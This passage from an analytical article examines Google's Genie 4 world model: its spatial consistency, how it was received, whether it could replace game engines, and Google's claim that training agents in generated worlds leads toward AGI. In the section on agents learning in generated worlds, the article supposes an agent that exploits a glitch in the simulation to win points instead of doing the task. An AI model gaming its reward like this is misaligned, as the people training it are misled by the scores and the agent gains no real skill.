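Neither study tested Genie 4, which came out more than a year later, and video models have improved a lot since then. But the developer version of Genie 4 accepts a starting image, so researchers could give it the opening frame of a Physics-IQ scene and compare the video it generates with the real recording. The result wouldn't be strictly comparable with the scores of models given several opening frames, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

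### Do failures mean that Genie has no model of space?

Genie could produce a consistent street in two ways. It might contain information about where the buildings are, independent of the player's viewpoint, and draw each view from that information. Or it might adapt earlier frames so that each new one looks like a natural continuation. A tower that changes shape may seem to favour the second explanation.

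Popular AI argues that the failures don't justify concluding that Genie 4 lacks an internal spatial representation. They expose a problem with reliability, but too little is publicly known about the model's internal representation to show that it isn't spatial.

The lack of a stored map doesn't settle the question either. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) explains that Genie 3's consistency emerges without an explicit 3D model. Training may still have led the network to encode distances and positions implicitly, because they help it predict the next frame.

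Different failures also suggest different weaknesses. The error with the motorcyclist's helmet has little to do with space. The tower that went from square to round apparently stayed where it was, so the model may have preserved its position but not its shape. If a second castle appeared on ground that had been empty, the layout changed, which is stronger evidence against a stable model of space.

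Successes are just as ambiguous. In the Genie 3 stills that The Decoder reproduces, the trees stayed in place for 40 seconds. The model's memory lasts one minute, so it could have drawn the later trees by adapting earlier pictures of them.

A view from a new direction is a better test. Suppose the player sees a house from the front, with a chimney at the left end of the roof, and then walks round to the back. The chimney should now be on the right. No earlier frame shows it there, so the model can't produce the correct picture by copying one.

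Walking round a city block tests a larger area. After four right turns, the player should be back at the same shop front. A model that only generates a plausible next street at each corner would bring the shop back only by chance. If each side of the block takes ten seconds, the walk fits into a one-minute session. The player can repeat it 20 times and calculate an interval as before.

Even a high score would be indirect evidence. Researchers could look for a spatial model directly by training a small program to read an object's position from Genie's internal values while the object is out of view. If changing those values made the object reappear in a different place, that would be strong evidence that Genie uses them to represent space. Subscribers receive only pictures and sound, so the experiment would need Google's cooperation.

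## How the release was received

Most published opinion about Genie 4 dates from the October preview, when only testers chosen by Google could use the model. The subscriber release three weeks later led to a second round of articles, but most only repeated Google's announcement.

### Reactions to the October preview

Many early reactions were about the speed of progress. *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, quotes an unnamed person in the industry who pointed out that two years earlier AI couldn't even draw hands correctly in a still picture. *刚刚，谷歌 Genie 4 发布，120 秒的世界却让我看见 AI 的未来* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, says in its headline that a 120-second world gave the writer a glimpse of AI's future.

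Few of the people reacting could have used the model. Google's post introducing Genie 4 on X had 179,000 views and about 2,200 likes in the copy shown in Popular AI's 30 October article, and most of those viewers could judge the model only from Google's own clips. Popular AI accepted that sound and talking characters made the worlds more convincing, but wanted evidence that the underlying scene stayed the same.

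Some of the games press was skeptical of Genie before Genie 4 existed. PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here*, an article about Genie 3, sums up its reaction as "Impressive, I guess, but also, why?" It recalls that the game designer Tim Schafer found AI music in the style of Mozart technically impressive but asked who cared, because it wasn't Mozart.

Longer memory or better sound wouldn't resolve Schafer's objection. If players value a game partly because particular people made it, even a flawless generated world lacks something they want. The objection is weaker when nobody expects the world to be a finished work, as when a director uses one to plan a shot.

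### Reactions to the November release

The November articles are mostly short summaries. AlternativeTo covers the release in three brief paragraphs, and らぼまる lists six sentences from Google's post with a Japanese summary. The Swedish news site Techkoll labels its article, *Google Deepmind öppnar världsmodellen Genie 4 för prenumeranter på AI Ultra* (2026), as written by AI and reviewed by a named editor. The article's three listed sources are Google's post and two news reports about the release. Articles like these can't confirm one another because they all depend on the same announcement.

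gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026) goes further and offers a verdict, calling the combination of sound, interactivity and spatial coherence a meaningful step beyond earlier versions. It also presents the 720p picture as an improvement, although Genie 3 had the same resolution in August 2025. The verdict may be right, but the mistake suggests that the site hadn't compared the two models closely.

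A prospective subscriber can learn from the November coverage what Google has added, but little about how well it works. In January, by contrast, Google gave journalists early access to the Genie 3 prototype, and within days Peters and Bellan had published accounts of what worked and what didn't.

The timing may have contributed to this. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the same day as the Genie 4 update, and らぼまる's list of recent stories also includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, which had reached GitHub's programming assistant a day earlier. Reviewers with limited time had newer general-purpose models to test, which far more readers could use.

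Restricted access has also limited how many people can give an opinion. Nkosi is concerned about how far data centres are from subscribers in Africa.

The price is another barrier for people who are only curious. A month of the $200 plan costs about as much as three new big-budget games at $70 each, which don't cut off play after a couple of minutes. But a studio that would otherwise pay an artist for a week of concept drawings might find the price trivial.

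### What testers have used it for

The best account of testers' work comes from Google, as reported by 第一财经. According to Google, game developers are turning early ideas into worlds they can explore, and filmmakers are entering simulated scenes to try different versions of a shot. Google presumably chose which feedback to publish, and the report doesn't name any testers or finished projects.

According to 第一财经, game developers use text prompts to test visual style, materials and ways of interacting before writing any game engine code. A small team deciding whether to set its detective game in a manor house or a neon-lit city could walk through both in an afternoon. Twenty two-minute sessions with the developer version would cost about $240.

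The team could use this kind of prototype to tell whether rain on neon signs suits the story. They would learn much less about whether a jump feels right, because that depends on exact distances and responsive controls, and the finished game would run on different software with different physics.

Filmmakers adjust the camera, lighting, dialogue and action. A director might ask for a conversation on a railway platform, watch it from above, then ask for dusk and watch it from the train. The platform should stay more consistent if the director makes these changes in one session than if they generate two separate worlds. The director can tolerate some inconsistency because the scene will be shot on a real platform.

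Popular AI makes a similar distinction, saying that an extra castle tower might be manageable for a filmmaker exploring a shot but is a problem for a game designer who needs a lasting world. The early uses that Google describes are therefore well chosen given the model's weaknesses, since in both a person takes an idea from the generated world and makes the finished work with other tools.

Historical scenes are riskier because viewers may take an invented detail for a fact. In Google's Fort Worth Stockyards example, Rivas and colleagues describe a 1920s scene with saloons, vintage cars and trading posts. The United States banned the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, so a street of open saloons belongs to an earlier decade. The scene works as entertainment, but a teacher would have to check it against period photographs.

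### Will generated worlds replace game engines?

The idea that Genie could make game engines unnecessary appears more often in headlines and jokes than in detailed arguments. 雷峰网 asks in its headline whether Genie 4 will blow up the game engine, but its analysis focuses on the technical obstacles. 第一财经 quotes an internet user who joked that game studios were holding a long meeting that day.

Shares in several game companies fell in January after Project Genie opened. The app ended every session after 60 seconds, so investors must have been guessing about what future versions could replace. Share prices are weak evidence of whether those guesses are right.

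The case for replacement is reasonable. Much of the cost of a large game goes into building things that players see briefly, such as the inside of a shop or a street they drive down once. Genie generates these only when someone looks at them. In about 18 months, it also went from being too slow for play to running in real time. Anyone who expects that pace to continue could expect the remaining faults to disappear too.

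Zhang Junbo, who heads the Chinese business of the major game-engine company Unity, told Yicai (第一财经) before Genie 4 came out that he didn't really believe in generating a game from one sentence. He expects AI to transform a production process that used to need dozens of kinds of specialist, but he thinks the game engine will become the hub that connects AI models, artwork, code and publishing.

Zhang has an obvious interest in the survival of game engines, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that models mostly produce artwork and worlds to experience, while a game also needs rules, numerical systems and logic for how things interact. He adds that a game's makers have to keep improving and running it for years.

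Exact numbers matter in a fantasy game with a shop. When a player with 80 coins buys a sword for 50, an engine subtracts one stored number from the other and displays 30. Genie has to draw the right number on the screen and keep the balance correct through every later purchase. Even if it always got the sum right, the designers would have no exact values to adjust. If the sword turns out to be too powerful, an engine lets them reduce its damage from 12 points to 10 for every player. With Genie, they could only write that swords are slightly weaker and see what happens.

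Running a game over the long term raises further problems. A player who stops on Friday expects to find the same sword on Monday, and two friends playing together need to see the same shop. Developers normally find a fault by repeating the player's actions, which is difficult when the model can generate a different world from the same prompt.

The cost is also far too high for an ordinary game. Twenty hours of play would cost about $7,260 at Google's developer price. Google would have to cut that price by about 99% to match the $70 a player might pay for a conventional game, and the studio would still have nothing left for its own work. The player would also have to play in 600 two-minute sessions.

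第一财经 reports that some in the industry expect a compromise in which world models supply material and a game engine organises it into a product. This would be difficult with Genie because an engine needs solid objects with surfaces that characters can collide with, but Genie produces pictures and sound. Someone would have to reconstruct the scene in 3D from the video, or use a different kind of world model that produces 3D objects.

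According to gen-ai.news, developers can build Genie 4 into games without running the model themselves. A developer's own program could store the player's coins and possessions as ordinary numbers, display them over the picture, and send Genie an instruction when something changes. The coin counter would then be reliable, although the picture might still show a sword the player had sold.

Zhang's objections therefore apply much more strongly to games that people play for weeks than to a two-minute flight through a city of glass, which needs no coins, opponents or saved progress. Genie could create a new kind of short entertainment without taking much away from existing games.

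### The path to general intelligence

Google's ambitions for Genie go beyond games. In its October announcement, it called the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", quoted in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can handle most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

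Google had made nearly the same claim when it introduced Genie 3. According to *Genie 3 World Model Produces Minutes of Video in Real Time* (Parisi, 2025), the company called world models "a key steppingstone" because they could give AI agents unlimited simulations to train in. The claim is therefore about a long-term plan and doesn't depend on anything Google discovered with Genie 4.

The plan will work only if agents can learn useful skills in generated worlds and still use them in the real one.

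### Can agents learn in generated worlds?

Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention more than a decade of work at DeepMind on simulated training, including simulated environments for robotics and agents that mastered real-time strategy games. Agents in simulations often learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that raised it.

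Genie's advantage is the variety of environments it can generate. To teach an agent to unlock doors in a conventional simulator, developers have to build corridors, doors and keys. An agent that practises in only five corridors may memorise them. With Genie, a researcher could write descriptions of a thousand corridors, or have a language model write them, and the agent would have to learn something about doors in general.

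Scoring is harder because Genie has no record of whether the door is open. Another model has to award the agent points based on the pictures, and it will sometimes be wrong.

An agent can also learn to exploit faults in a simulated world. For example, if a locked door is sometimes unlocked after the agent looks away and back, the agent could earn more points by turning around repeatedly than by searching for the key, even though this never works on a real door.

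At the developer price, 10,000 two-minute practice attempts would cost about $121,000 and take nearly two weeks if run one after another. Researchers could save time by running many sessions at once, but the cost would be the same. Google may pay much less to use its own model, which would give its researchers an advantage over outsiders.

DeepMind's demonstration of SIMA opening doors in Genie 2 tested an existing agent, so it doesn't show that practising in a generated scene improved the agent. In May, Rivas and colleagues made a stronger claim, that Genie had enabled agents "to learn and reason in complex virtual settings", but they gave no scores and no comparison with agents trained elsewhere.

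### Does the training carry over to reality?

Google says that realistic training brings agents closer to "successful deployment in the physical world", but Popular AI points out that the demonstrations don't show that a robot trained in Genie 4's worlds would perform equally well outside them.

Variety can help here too, because a simulation doesn't have to be perfect if its errors differ. If the floor is too slippery in one world and too sticky in the next, a robot has to learn to walk on both, and a real floor is probably somewhere in between. But variety doesn't help with an error that appears in every world. If cups never break in any simulated kitchen, the robot learns that it can drop them.

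Genie 4's controls also limit what a robot could learn from it. Genie 4 accepts keyboard, mouse and text input, while a real robot has to move each of its joints by the right amount. An agent could practise finding its way to the kitchen, but it would need other training to pick up a cup without crushing it. Even in the checkers demonstration, written captions steered the simulated robot. 第一财经 describes Google's own aim in similarly limited terms, as a step towards safe virtual environments for observing how agents and robots navigate.

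Driving is a more promising case. In their May post, Rivas and colleagues mention Waymo's use of Genie to simulate roads. Simulation is valuable to a driverless-car company because dangerous situations are rare. If a sofa falls from a lorry in front of a car once every million miles on average, a fleet that drives a million miles has about a 37% chance of never encountering one. A simulator can create this situation on request, in rain or at night, without putting anyone at risk.

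Waymo can also find errors in simulated roads by comparing them with what its cars record on real ones. But the post devotes only part of one sentence to this work. It doesn't specify whether the company uses Genie to train its driving system or only to test it, and gives no evidence that the cars drive better as a result.

To test this directly, researchers would give two copies of the same driving system equal amounts of practice, one partly in Genie worlds and the other entirely in existing simulators. They would then compare the copies on real recordings that neither had seen, and eventually on the road. If the Genie-trained copy handled rare events better, that would be good evidence that the training carries over.

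### Schwartz's objection

Writing in TechRadar, Eric Hal Schwartz is sceptical of linking Genie 4 to AGI. He calls Genie 4 an extraordinary piece of technology but complains that Google can't seem to announce an impressive AI achievement without bringing AGI into it. His main objection, given in the headline, is that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one.

Google could reply that Genie doesn't have to understand anything for the plan to work, just as pilots learn from flight simulators that don't understand flying. Schwartz's objection is about the simulator, but the plan depends on whether agents trained in it learn useful skills.

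This is a good reply, but it needs evidence from Google. Pilots can rely on a flight simulator because engineers have compared its behaviour with measurements from real aircraft. If the simulated plane stalled at the wrong speed, a pilot could learn a dangerous habit. Google would need comparable measurements for Genie, at least for the skills it wants agents to learn.

Schwartz is also right to be wary of the phrase "stepping stone", which could describe almost any advance in AI. If a robot trained in Genie worlds learned to tidy any kitchen, that would be a major achievement in robotics, and Google could fairly call it a step towards AGI, even though the robot still couldn't draft a contract or diagnose an illness. The claim would be easier to judge if Google named a real-world task that it expects Genie-trained agents to do better than other agents, and published the results.
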